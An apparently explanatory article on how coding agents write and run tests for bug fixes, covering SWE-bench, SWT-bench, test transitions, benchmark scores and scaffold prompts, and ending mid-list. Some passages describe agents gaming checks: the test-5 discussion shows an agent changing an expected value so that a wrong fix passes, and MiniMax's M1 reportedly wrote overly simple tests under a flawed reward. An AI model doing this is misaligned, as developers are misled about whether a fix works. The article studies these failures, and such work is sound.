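# How good are the tests that coding agents write for their own bug fixes?

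## Bug fixes and the tests that check them

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a software project by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands until it has finished the task a person gave it. When the task is to fix a reported bug, the agent often also writes code to check its change. This may be a short script that reproduces the bug, or a test that stays in the project permanently. Such a test is good evidence for a fix only if it fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is properly fixed. An agent can see its own test pass without knowing whether either condition holds.

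### From a bug report to hidden tests

On GitHub, where most projects in this field keep their code, users report bugs in *issues*, which describe what went wrong and often include an example. In one issue for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a user reported that calling the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" stopped Python with an error about a variable that had no value yet. A developer fixes such a bug by writing a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The developer submits the patch in a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change, and a careful developer includes new tests in the same pull request. The test for the SymPy bug calls `kernS` on the text from the issue and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1).

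A *test* is code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and either passes or fails. The line that states the required result is the *assertion*. In Python, `assert f(3) == 9` does nothing if the two sides are equal and raises an error if they differ. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for tests written from bug reports, counts any error during the run as a failure. A test can therefore fail because the program is wrong or because the test itself contains a typo.

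Testers call the source of a test's expected result the *oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To judge that answer, the tester must already know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. That knowledge may come from a written description of what the program should do, a second program, a person, or what a language model learned in training. The tester may also copy the expected result from what the function returns today, but Mughal and Bilal point out that this catches only later changes, not a bug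 that is already there. A tester can tell that `kernS` should not crash without looking anything up, but a plausible wrong number is harder to recognise.

In a coding agent, a second piece of software connects the language model to the project. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *scaffold* for this software, meaning the interface and rules that govern the model's tools and feedback. Other writers call it a harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which a user gives an agent a failing test. The model issues a shell command to run the test, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. The model then issues calls to read the relevant file, make an edit and run the test again. After each step, the scaffold adds the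 result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model. A *run* is one such attempt, from the first message to the submitted patch. The feedback the model gets on its own fix during a run depends largely on which commands it issues.

Researchers usually take their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests with known solutions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original, larger set, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each one's new tests without and with the rest of the pull request, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing or if the project would not install. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, and has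 to produce a patch.

The agent does not see the developers' tests, which are used to grade its patch afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these *hidden tests*. Some fail on the old code and pass with the developers' change, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others pass both before and after the change, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. A task counts as *resolved* only if the agent's patch passes both groups. For the Verified subset, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

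The screening did not catch every problem. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because some hidden tests reject correct fixes and models had seen solutions in training, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". The set is still convenient for studying agents' own tests because every task supplies a report, the code before the fix and a change that the developers accepted, so a researcher can run an agent's test on both versions of the code. But "resolved" means that a patch passed the hidden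 tests, which is not quite the same as being correct.

### One bug, three versions of the code

A small invented bug is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting or, if the list has an even number of entries, the average of the two in the middle. A project contains this function:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
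    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

A user reports that `median([1,2,3,4])` returns 3 but should return 2.5. The function correctly returns the middle entry for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle entries instead of their average. The code before the fix is the *buggy version*.

An agent reads the report and writes the following:

```python
def median(numbers):
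    s = sorted(numbers)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[mid]
    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) // 2
```

The agent understood the problem but made a mistake in the last line, where it used a double slash. In Python, a double slash divides and rounds down to a whole number, so `median([1,2,3,4])` now returns 2. The developers' accepted change is identical except that it uses a single slash there, which keeps the fraction, so it returns 2.5. The code with the agent's change is the *candidate fix*, and the code with the developers' change is the *gold fix*. The original code and both fixes return the middle element for every list of odd length.

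Before editing anything, the agent might run a one-line program, `print(median([1,2,3,4]))`, and see the output 3. This is a *reproduction script*, a temporary program that triggers the bug so that the agent can observe it. The script doesn't check whether 3 is correct, so the model has to judge the output, which makes the model the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore count statements that print values separately from assertions, which state a condition to check. Some temporary scripts do contain assertions, however, and report success or failure by themselves.

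*Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) defines a *reproduction test* as one that fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, state the same two conditions and regard such a test as an oracle for both the presence of the defect and the correctness of a patch. The second role is more doubtful, as the fourth of the six tests below shows.

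A *regression test* stays in the project to detect regressions, which are faults where something that used to work stops working after a change. If the developers keep a reproduction test after the fix, it becomes a regression test, because it can detect the bug if it returns. Many regression tests never had a bug to reproduce. For example, a check that `median([1,2,3])` is 2 is a reasonable regression test even if it has always passed.

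### Four transitions, six tests

Running one test on the code before and after a fix gives two results, and so four possible combinations, or *transitions*. Unless somebody names another fix, "after" means on the gold fix. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, have a descriptive name for each:

- *Fail-to-pass*: the test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Their name is "fault-revealing".
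- *Pass-to-pass*: the test passes on both. They call it "weak", because it does not separate faulty from correct behaviour, though it may still guard something else.
- *Fail-to-fail*: the test fails on both, for instance because it expects a wrong value or cannot run at all. They call it "invalid".
- *Pass-to-fail*: the test passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. They call it "fault-enforcing", since it demands the faulty behaviour.

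Here are six tests an agent might write for the median bug, with their results on all three versions. Each column heading shows what that version returns for [1,2,3,4].

| Test | Buggy version (3) | Candidate fix (2) | Gold fix (2.5) | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `median([1,2,3]) == 2` | pass | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| 2. `median([1,2,3,4])` is an integer | pass | pass | fail | pass-to-fail |
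| 3. `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` | fail | pass | fail | fail-to-fail |
| 4. `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` | fail | pass | pass | fail-to-pass |
| 5. `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | fail | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| 6. a test with a misspelled import | fail | fail | fail | fail-to-fail |

Test 1 uses a list of odd length, so it does not trigger the bug. When it passes, the agent learns that the edit has not broken odd lists, which is useful, but learns nothing about the reported problem. Xu and Wu (2026) describe a more realistic case in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. An agent repairs a date-formatting function that handles regional settings wrongly, then checks that the function returns a string, which it also did before the repair.

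Test 2 also checks the type of the result, which does harm in this function. The wrong answers 3 and 2 are whole numbers and the right answer is not, so the agent has written part of the bug into the test as a requirement. The agent gets no warning of this, because the test passes both before and after its edit. As Charoosaei and colleagues explain, when somebody later corrects the function, the test fails on correct code, and a developer has to find out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

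Test 3 expects the value 2, which is what the candidate fix returns. The agent may have run its own function and copied the answer, or made the same rounding mistake in both the fix and the test. Because the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, it looks like proof that the fix is correct. A test that rejects the gold fix is *misaligned*, and one that also fails on the buggy version and passes on the agent's own fix is *candidate-specific*, a term from Xu and Wu. Test 3 is both, so a project that kept it would reject the developers' own fix.

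Test 4 gives the same results on the first two versions, and what it asserts about medians is true. It fully meets the definition of a reproduction test. But it would also accept 2, 17 or minus 1, because it rules out only the one wrong answer in the bug report. When it passes, the agent can conclude only that the old symptom is gone. A fail-to-pass test that accepts many wrong fixes is a *lax* test.

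Only test 5 can show the agent its mistake. Its expected value comes from the bug report, and it fails because the candidate fix is wrong. The agent can then repair the division, or it can decide that the test is mistaken and change the expected value from 2.5 to 2. That change turns test 5 into test 3 and makes every test pass, even though the fix is still wrong.

Test 6 stops at the import line and never calls `median`, so its failure on the buggy version is unrelated to the bug. An agent that checks only whether a test fails before the fix could mistake this for a successful reproduction. Filippelli and colleagues list similar mistakes in real generated tests, such as references to files that do not exist and errors in the test environment. The error message shows the difference, since test 5 ends in a failed assertion and test 6 in an import error. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes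 reproduction tests, therefore compares a failing test and its output with the bug report before accepting the test. It sends a test that passes on the buggy code back for revision, because that test has not reproduced the bug.

### What the agent can see

The agent never sees the gold column, because a new bug has no accepted fix yet and a benchmark's organisers withhold the fix. It gets the candidate column whenever it runs a test after editing the code. To get the buggy column, it has to run the test before editing, or temporarily set its edits aside and run the test on the old code. This requires no gold fix, as Mündler and colleagues note, so any agent could do it.

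An agent that skips this step has only one column of results, in which Tests 1 to 4 all pass and each seem to support a fix that is wrong. Xu and Wu observe that an agent can't tell from the usual loop of commands and outputs whether a passing check would also have passed on the buggy version.

Running the tests on the old code shows that tests 1 and 2 could not have detected the bug. But the two tests in each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6) have identical results on the first two versions, even though one passes on the gold fix and the other fails. The agent can't tell them apart by pass and fail results on those two versions alone, so it has to use the bug report to work out what the function should return, or at least read the error messages.

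Researchers who have the gold fix can fill in the last column to find misaligned tests that the agent could not detect directly. Even then, the transition alone does not show whether a test catches a wrong answer. Tests 4 and 5 are both fail-to-pass, but one accepts the agent's wrong answer and the other catches it.

*Coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during a test, does not distinguish these tests either. Tests 2 to 5 all call `median` on the same list, so they run the same lines whatever they assert. Even test 1 runs every line of the buggy version of the function, and it passes. Telling test 4 from test 5 requires running both on an incorrect fix.

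## How SWT-bench scores a reproduction test

SWT-bench measures how often language models write fail-to-pass tests. Mündler and colleagues built it from SWE-bench, which contains many bugs with known fixes. The agent receives the same issue text and old code as in SWE-bench, but submits a patch that adds or changes tests instead of a fix. A grading program runs those tests on the buggy code, then again with the gold fix applied. The agent sees neither the gold fix nor the developers' own tests.

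### The tasks

Mündler and colleagues started from the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench and dropped 311, leaving 1,983. In those 311 tasks, the gold fix did not reliably pass the developers' own tests, so it wasn't useful for grading. Some tests for Django, a web framework, were *flaky*, meaning they could pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Web requests in these tests sometimes returned a server error. In Sphinx, a documentation generator, the tool that prepares the test environment blocked other programs that the tests needed. Some SymPy tests ran out of time.

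The average issue is 318 words long and concerns a project of about 1,500 files and 337,000 lines. The projects' existing tests run about 70% of the lines in the code that needs patching, but almost none of them go from failing to passing when the gold fix is applied, so the agent nearly always has to write a new check. The developers had to do so too, and added about three tests per task on average, of which roughly two thirds were fail-to-pass.

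Running an agent on all 1,983 tasks is expensive, so researchers usually run a subset. SWT-bench Lite has 276 tasks and corresponds to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. SWT-bench Verified has 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. That set was screened, so its issues probably describe the correct behaviour more clearly than Lite issues do. Scores on the two subsets are therefore not directly comparable.

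### Success and change coverage

An agent may submit several tests for one bug. The submission succeeds if at least one test is fail-to-pass and no test fails on the gold fix. Additional pass-to-pass tests don't affect the result. The *success rate* is the share of tasks with a successful submission.

Mündler and colleagues also measure *change coverage*, which is roughly the share of the gold fix's changed lines that the new tests run. The formula is:

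change coverage = (r + a) / (R + A)

- R is the number of executable lines that the gold fix removes, and A is the number that it adds. A modified line counts once as removed and once as added.
- r is the number of removed lines that run more often on the buggy version once the new tests join the existing ones.
- a is the number of added lines that run more often on the fixed version once the new tests join.

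A line counts as executable if the project's existing tests or the developers' new tests run it, which excludes documentation and configuration files. In 1% of tasks, the fix has no executable lines, and Mündler and colleagues omit those tasks from the coverage average.

The gold fix for the median bug removes one line and adds four:

```
     s = sorted(numbers)
-    return s[len(s) // 2]
+    mid = len(s) // 2
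+    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
+        return s[mid]
+    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

Suppose the project already has a test with an odd-length list, and the developers add one with an even-length list. All five changed lines are then executable. A new test that calls `median([1,2,3,4])` runs the removed line on the buggy version. On the fixed version it runs three of the four added lines, because only odd-length lists reach `return s[mid]`. Its change coverage is (1 + 3) / (1 + 4), or 80%. The table gives both measures for several possible submissions.

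| Tests in the submission | Success? | Change coverage |
|---|---|---|
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | yes | 80% |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` | yes | 80% |
| `median([1,2,3]) == 2` | no: passes on both versions | 80% |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` and `median([1,2,3]) == 2` | yes | 100% |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` and `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` | no: the second fails on the gold fix | 80% |
| a test with a misspelled import | no | 0% |

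The test on `[1,2,3]` reaches 80% even though it cannot detect the bug and the project already had a test like it, because the formula counts lines that run more often, whether or not they ran before. High change coverage without success therefore usually means that the agent found the right part of the program but didn't check the right thing there. Under the success rule, the lax test `!= 3` counts as a full success, but a good test gets no credit if the agent submits a wrong one with it.

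The developers' own tests average only 72.0% change coverage on Lite. Their coverage can fall below 100% because a changed line counts as executable if any existing test runs it, even if the developers' new tests don't. SWE-agent, one of the agents Mündler and colleagues tried, averaged 64.7% on the tasks where it succeeded and 19.1% where it did not. So most of its unsuccessful tests ran little of the code that the developers later changed.

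### The first results, in 2024

Mündler and colleagues ran most of their comparison on Lite with OpenAI's GPT-4. They took three bug-fixing agents, SWE-agent, Aider and AutoCodeRover, and changed little more than the instructions, for example replacing "solve the issue" with "create unit tests that cover the issue". They compared the agents with LIBRO, an earlier method that asks a model for several tests, runs them, and picks the one whose error most resembles the issue. They also tried prompting the model once, without letting it run anything.

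| Method, with GPT-4 on Lite | At least one test fails on the buggy version | At least one test is fail-to-pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with an instruction to run its tests | 46.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| LIBRO | 60.1% | 15.2% | 14.1% |
| Aider | 57.6% | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Single request | 55.4% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| AutoCodeRover | 43.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

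SWE-agent succeeded on 44 of the 276 tasks (15.9%). When also told to run its tests before submitting them, it succeeded on 51 (18.5%). Four methods succeeded on 87 tasks between them, so they often succeeded on different bugs.

The gap between the first two columns matters because an agent without a fix can observe only whether its test fails on the old code. Nearly half of SWE-agent's submissions contained a test that did, but only about a third of those contained a fail-to-pass test. The other failing tests had some other fault and still failed after the fix. In 2024, then, a new test's failure on the old code was weak evidence that it had reproduced the bug. Aider lost a further four points because it sometimes submitted a fail-to-pass test together with another test that failed on the gold fix.

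Some of the early difficulty came from the patch format rather than from testing. The standard format requires exact line numbers and word-for-word copies of the old lines. Using it in a single request, GPT-4 produced a usable patch for only 48.6% of the tasks and succeeded on 3.6%. Mündler and colleagues designed a more forgiving format in which the model inserts or replaces whole functions. With that format, usable patches rose to 89.5% and successes to 9.4%, the figure in the table.

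Whether SWE-agent could fix an issue had little relation to whether it could write a successful test for it. Of 276 tasks, it wrote successful tests for 44 and, when asked to fix the bugs instead, resolved 50. It succeeded at both on 7 tasks, while chance alone would produce an overlap of about 8 (44 × 50 / 276). *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024), from LogicStar, which developed the benchmark with ETH Zurich, adds that agents that are good at fixing bugs overall also tend to be good at testing, even though success at the two doesn't correlate issue by issue. The SWE-agent numbers are small and come from a model that failed most of the time at both fixing and testing, so they may not hold for current models.

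### How later systems improved

Several research groups have since built systems for this one task. Most of their techniques address tests that fail for the wrong reason, which is the problem shown in the table.

AssertFlip, from the University of Waterloo, begins with a test that *passes* on the buggy version and then inverts it. For the median bug, the model might first assert that `median([1,2,3,4])` is 3. If this test passes, it shows that the import, the set-up and the call all work. The model then rewrites the assertion so that the test fails while the bug is present. The quality of the final test still depends on how the model rewrites the assertion. The easiest change is to assert `!= 3`, but the stronger `== 2.5` requires the model to get the right answer from the bug report.

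Other systems run the test and use the error to revise it. *Issue2Test* (2025) describes a system that gathers related files and the project's own guidelines, writes a candidate test, and refines it until it fails for the reason given in the issue. It criticizes an earlier generator, Auto-TDD, for not requiring a failing test. Auto-TDD wrote fail-to-pass tests for 21.7% of the Lite tasks. Echo, another generator, also relies on feedback from running the test. *ReProAgent* also compares the failure with the report, but it analyzes the bug's root cause and writes a test plan before the model writes any test code.

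Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, explain IBM's e-Otter++ in more detail. The version for Java works as follows:

1. The model picks 50 files that look relevant from a list of all file names, then picks functions from those files by name, and only then reads the functions' code and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. It chooses a location for the new test file and the imports it will need. It has to choose from locations and imports that already exist in the project, which keeps it from inventing any.
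3. It writes one test from the issue and this material.
4. The system runs the test on the buggy version. The model reads the output and judges whether the test is failing because of the reported problem. If not, the model rewrites the test, up to ten times.
5. The system repeats the process with varied prompts to get several candidates and selects one to submit. In the Python version, one source of variety is to have a model reword the issue.

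In step 4, the model judges the failure without a fix, so its judgement is only as good as its understanding of the report. A test that wrongly expects the median to be 2 would still fail with a plausible assertion error.

Success also depends on the information the model is given. Mündler and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the length of the issue, but was slightly lower for very long issues. In a separate experiment on 172 tasks, telling the model which test file to edit raised the success rate of a single request from 8.1% to 15.1%. Filippelli and colleagues, who studied the failures of AssertFlip and of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, report a significant improvement from adding information to the issue description.

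Model developers can also train models directly to write tests, as the SWE-Tester project does. The clearest numbers come from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. According to MiniMax's *M2.1*, the company's earlier M1 model was trained with a badly designed reward and consistently wrote overly simple tests, which let many wrong fixes through. For M2.1, the company created training examples from GitHub pull requests and the model's own patches. In MiniMax's tests, the score on SWT-bench rose from 32.8% for M2 to 69.3% for M2.1, while the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved rose only from 69.4% to 74.0%. Other changes between the versions may have contributed to the larger gain on SWT-bench, but the difference fits the earlier finding that fixing and testing are partly separate skills.

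### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The official SWT-Bench leaderboard at swtbench.com lists both old and new systems. As of March 2026, its results were not labeled by subset. The older ones match the Lite results from 2024, so the newer ones are probably Lite results too. The best system that writes ordinary tests was e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 52.5%. The highest score, 89.1%, belonged to DevstralTestGen, which uses Mistral AI's Devstral 2 model. It is apparently in a separate class for systems that write stand-alone scripts instead of fitting tests into the project's test framework, which removes one source of errors.

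Scores on Verified are higher. In September 2025, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* announced 84% for a system that combines several agents and models, up from a previous best of 75.8% by the OpenHands team. LogicStar co-created the benchmark and sells a bug-fixing product, so it has an interest in the result.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, working in OpenHands, wrote a fail-to-pass test for 72.3% of the Verified tasks when it produced a fix and a test in the same run. That was 11.8 points more than when it wrote only a test. CoHarden, the system proposed in the paper, revises the test and the fix together over several rounds and reached 78.9%.

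| System | Model | Subset | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with an instruction to run its tests | GPT-4 | Lite | 18.5% | Mündler and colleagues |
| OpenHands, basic version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | probably Lite | 22.8% | SWT-Bench |
| OpenHands, "CI setup" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | probably Lite | 28.3% | SWT-Bench |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | probably Lite | 38.0% | SWT-Bench |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | probably Lite | 52.5% | SWT-Bench |
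| OpenHands, test only | GPT-5-mini | Verified | 60.5% | *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* |
| OpenHands, fix and test together | GPT-5-mini | Verified | 72.3% | *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* |
| CoHarden | GPT-5-mini | Verified | 78.9% | *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* |
| LogicStar | several | Verified | 84% | LogicStar |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | 69.5% | MiniMax |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | not stated | 79.7% | MiniMax |
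| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | not stated | 80.2% | MiniMax |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.2 | not stated | 80.7% | MiniMax |

MiniMax ran each model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and averaged four runs. Its top three models are within one point of each other, so their order means little. The two rows for OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 5.5 points with the same model, which gives an idea of how much the set-up around a model can matter. ("CI" is short for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of a project.)

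The OpenHands team also runs the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that compares models inside the same scaffold and uses SWT-bench for its software-testing category. When the index started in January 2026 with nine models, OpenHands (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first at writing tests. Three months later, with newer models included, *The OpenHands Index* (Michelini and Neubig) still showed Claude models well ahead in testing, although GPT-5.5 was very competitive overall.

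Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 probably score higher, but success rates already above 80% leave limited room for improvement, and some of the remaining tasks may not have a fair solution.

### TDD-Bench Verified and other languages

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues at IBM built a second benchmark, TDD-Bench Verified, on the same principle. TDD stands for test-driven development, which means writing the test before the code. *Otter*, the paper that introduces the benchmark, gives two uses for tests written before any fix: developers can work this way themselves, and they can use the tests to check patches from coding agents.

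TDD-Bench Verified keeps 449 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Like SWT-bench, it requires a fail-to-pass test. The main difference is that its grading program runs only the tests that the submission contributes, whereas SWT-bench's may run the whole test file, so an unrelated test in that file can affect the result. Ahmed and colleagues also propose the tddScore, a combined measure that takes coverage into account. According to Ahmed and Shinnar, models perform similarly on the two benchmarks.

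Ahmed and Shinnar extended this work to Java with TDD-Bench-Java. They collected 293 Java tasks from two existing multi-language benchmarks, ran the developers' tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks in which those tests went from failing to passing. After they removed duplicates, 250 tasks from 13 projects remained.

Java needed an extra rule, so Ahmed and Shinnar count a build error as a failure. Java programs are compiled before they run, and the compiler rejects a test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet. In Python, the same test would start and then stop with an error. A Java test can therefore be fail-to-pass merely because it correctly names something that the fix introduces. If the name is wrong, the test also fails on the fixed version.

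On these tasks e-Otter++ wrote fail-to-pass tests for 43.6% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. The same two models scored 69.5% and 80.7% in MiniMax's SWT-bench runs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scaffolds both differ, and e-Otter++ deliberately restricts what the model may do, while Claude Code lets it run commands freely. Still, a score of 80% on well-known Python projects doesn't guarantee a similar rate elsewhere. Java tasks also involve tests in new files more often, which is why the Java version of e-Otter++ always creates a new file. About 15% of the open-source Java tasks involve such tests, compared with less than 1% in TDD-Bench Verified, and most tests in IBM's private collection of 150 Java tasks are in new files.

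*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) extends the comparison to eight languages: Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. It uses the same success rule as SWT-bench.

### What a high score leaves open

All of these benchmarks rely on one reference fix per bug. Suppose a user reports that `median([])` stops with an index error. One developer might make the function return nothing, and another might make it raise a clearer error. If the issue doesn't say which is right, an agent has to guess, and a sensible test will fail on the reference fix half the time. The score also doesn't measure how many wrong fixes a test would accept.

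Some of the Verified tasks probably involve guesses of this kind. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, focused on tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had hidden tests that reject correct solutions. This finding does not transfer directly to SWT-bench, where grading uses the gold fix instead of the hidden tests. But if a hidden test requires a detail that the issue never mentions, the gold fix must contain that detail, and an agent's own test may well expect something different.

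Flaky tests are another source of error. Mündler and colleagues removed the tasks in which the developers' tests were unreliable, but an agent's new test may use a network connection or a slow function that the developers' tests avoided. If an otherwise successful test fails randomly just once on the fixed version, it is scored as a failure.

The tasks are also public, and nearly all of them predate the training of current models. The developers' tests are in the same pull requests as their fixes, so a model that saw one in training may have seen the other. Mündler and colleagues compared issues from after April 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended, with an equal number of earlier ones. In a single request, GPT-4 wrote fail-to-pass tests for 8.4% of the earlier issues and 4.8% of the later ones, but the samples were too small to show whether the difference was real. Ahmed and Shinnar built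 their private Java collection partly to avoid tasks that models may have seen in training.

SWE-bench includes a bug only if the developers wrote a fail-to-pass test for it, so bugs that are hard to test automatically are largely missing. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that SWT-bench covers issues that are easy to capture in a test, and that it does not measure whether an agent finds edge cases nobody reported.

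Most importantly for judging coding agents, these benchmarks usually have the agent write a test from a bug report without also working on a fix. An agent that is fixing a bug may not be told to write a test at all, and by the time it writes one, it may have settled on an explanation of the bug and changed the code to match. Mündler and colleagues came close to testing this situation only in a side experiment, in which they put a patch, sometimes a wrong one, into the model's prompt. The GPT-5-mini results suggest that working on a fix can help an agent write a valid test, at least when it is told to do both. They do not show how often agents write such tests, or run them on the old code, when told only to fix the bug.

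## How agents write and run tests while fixing a bug

When a user asks an agent to fix a bug and doesn't mention tests, the agent gets its guidance on testing from its scaffold. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) examined 67 systems that had competed on SWE-bench and found that some write their own reproduction tests, because the benchmark withholds the developers' tests until grading. Some scaffolds make writing these tests a fixed stage, while others only recommend it in the *prompt*, the instructions that the scaffold sends to the model with the bug report.

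### What the prompts recommend

The tips in the *SWE-agent* (2024) prompt are that the model should start by reproducing the bug, using any code in the issue, and rerun the reproduction script after attempting a fix. *Multi-SWT-Bench* contains a version of these tips with one more: if a successful script prints nothing, the model should add a last line that prints "Script completed successfully, no errors." This message confirms that the script ran to the end, but not that the result was right. With the bug in the median function, the message would appear whether the function returned 3, 2 or 2.5.

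Later prompts often reduce the advice to five steps. In late 2024, Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly as follows:

1. Explore the project.
2. Write a script that reproduces the error, and run it to confirm the error.
3. Edit the source code.
4. Rerun the script to confirm that the error is gone.
5. Think about edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty list) and make sure the fix handles them.

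OpenHands used this prompt unchanged at the time, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The SWE-agent instructions in *OmniCode* (2026) contain nearly the same steps. Epoch AI says its prompt is close to the one in the SWE-bench developers' "bash-only" runs, which it calls similar to Anthropic's. So agents in different evaluations often get much the same instructions. The SWE-agent version also states that the test files already contain all the necessary changes. That gives an agent little reason to add a permanent regression test, and probably helps explain why agents on this benchmark write temporary files instead.

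*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) follows a longer OpenHands prompt that divides the work into phases. Before fixing the bug, the model should run the project's existing tests, look at their format, write a minimal reproduction script, run it and adjust it if needed. It should then explain how the script reproduces the issue, which might expose a script that fails for an unrelated reason. After the edit, the model should rerun the script, add edge cases to it and run the existing tests for the code it changed.

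The prompts differ on what to do when a check still fails. The prompt in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* tells the model to revise its implementation until all tests pass. The prompt in *CodeLift* (2026) also allows the model to adjust the reproduction script if the script is buggy. Changing the implementation or the script can be wrong, since the mistake may be in the other one.

All these prompts only recommend the steps, even when the wording is firm. mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold from the SWE-agent team, calls its list a "Recommended Workflow". The model ends the run with a particular command, and the instructions don't require it to run a test first. Anthropic chose this kind of design to give the model as much control as possible. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lita* that even a recommended workflow can inflate benchmark scores, because it partly tells the model how to solve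 the task. OpenHands resolved more tasks than their own simpler scaffold with four of the five models they ran in both, and they attribute its lead to such hints. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the effect of the testing advice alone is unclear.

### Steps that the scaffold enforces

*Agentless* (2024) describes a system that does not leave reproduction to the model's judgement. Its program requests 40 tests for each issue and provides an example of the required format. Each test should print one of three messages. For the median bug, a test could look like this:

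```python
def test_median_even():
    try:
        result = median([1, 2, 3, 4])
    except Exception:
        print("Other issues")
        return
    if result == 2.5:
        print("Issue resolved")
    else:
        print("Issue reproduced")

test_median_even()
```

The program runs every test on the buggy version and discards any that does not print "Issue reproduced", such as a test that stops at a misspelled import. From the remaining tests, it keeps the one that occurs most often, ignoring differences in comments, spacing and test names. It later uses this test to help choose among candidate patches.

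The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this check confirms that the script fails, but not that it fails for the reported reason. With GPT-4o, Agentless obtained a test that printed the required message for 213 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. When its developers applied the gold fixes, only 94 of the 213 tests printed "Issue resolved". They attribute this partly to issue descriptions that lack the information needed for a complete test.

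*XAgent* (2026) describes a stricter check. One agent writes a reproduction script and a nearly identical *reference script* that should work correctly. For the median bug, the reproduction script might call the function on `[1,2,3,4]` and the reference script on `[1,2,3]`. The reproduction counts as successful only if the reference script runs without errors and the reproduction script shows the reported problem. This mostly rules out faults in the set-up, because they would affect both scripts. The agent could still be wrong about what the correct median is.

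Other scaffolds split the job among separate agents. In MASAI, as Martinez and Franch describe it, one agent works out a template for writing and running any test in the project, and another uses it to reproduce the issue. SpecRover has a reviewer agent that judges from the issue text whether the reproduction test is correct.

| Scaffold | Before the edit | After the edit | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
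| SWE-agent, 2024 tips | reproduce the bug | rerun the script | no |
| Anthropic's five steps | write and run a script | rerun it, think about edge cases | no |
| mini-SWE-agent | write a script | rerun it, test edge cases | no |
| OpenHands, phased prompt | run existing tests, write and run a script | rerun it, add edge cases, run existing tests | no |
| Agentless | generate 40 tests, keep one that reports the bug | run existing tests and the chosen test on candidate patches | yes |

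### A typical run

The median bug can illustrate a run under the recommended steps. The details are invented, but the order follows the prompts.

1. The model lists the project's files and opens the one that contains `median`.
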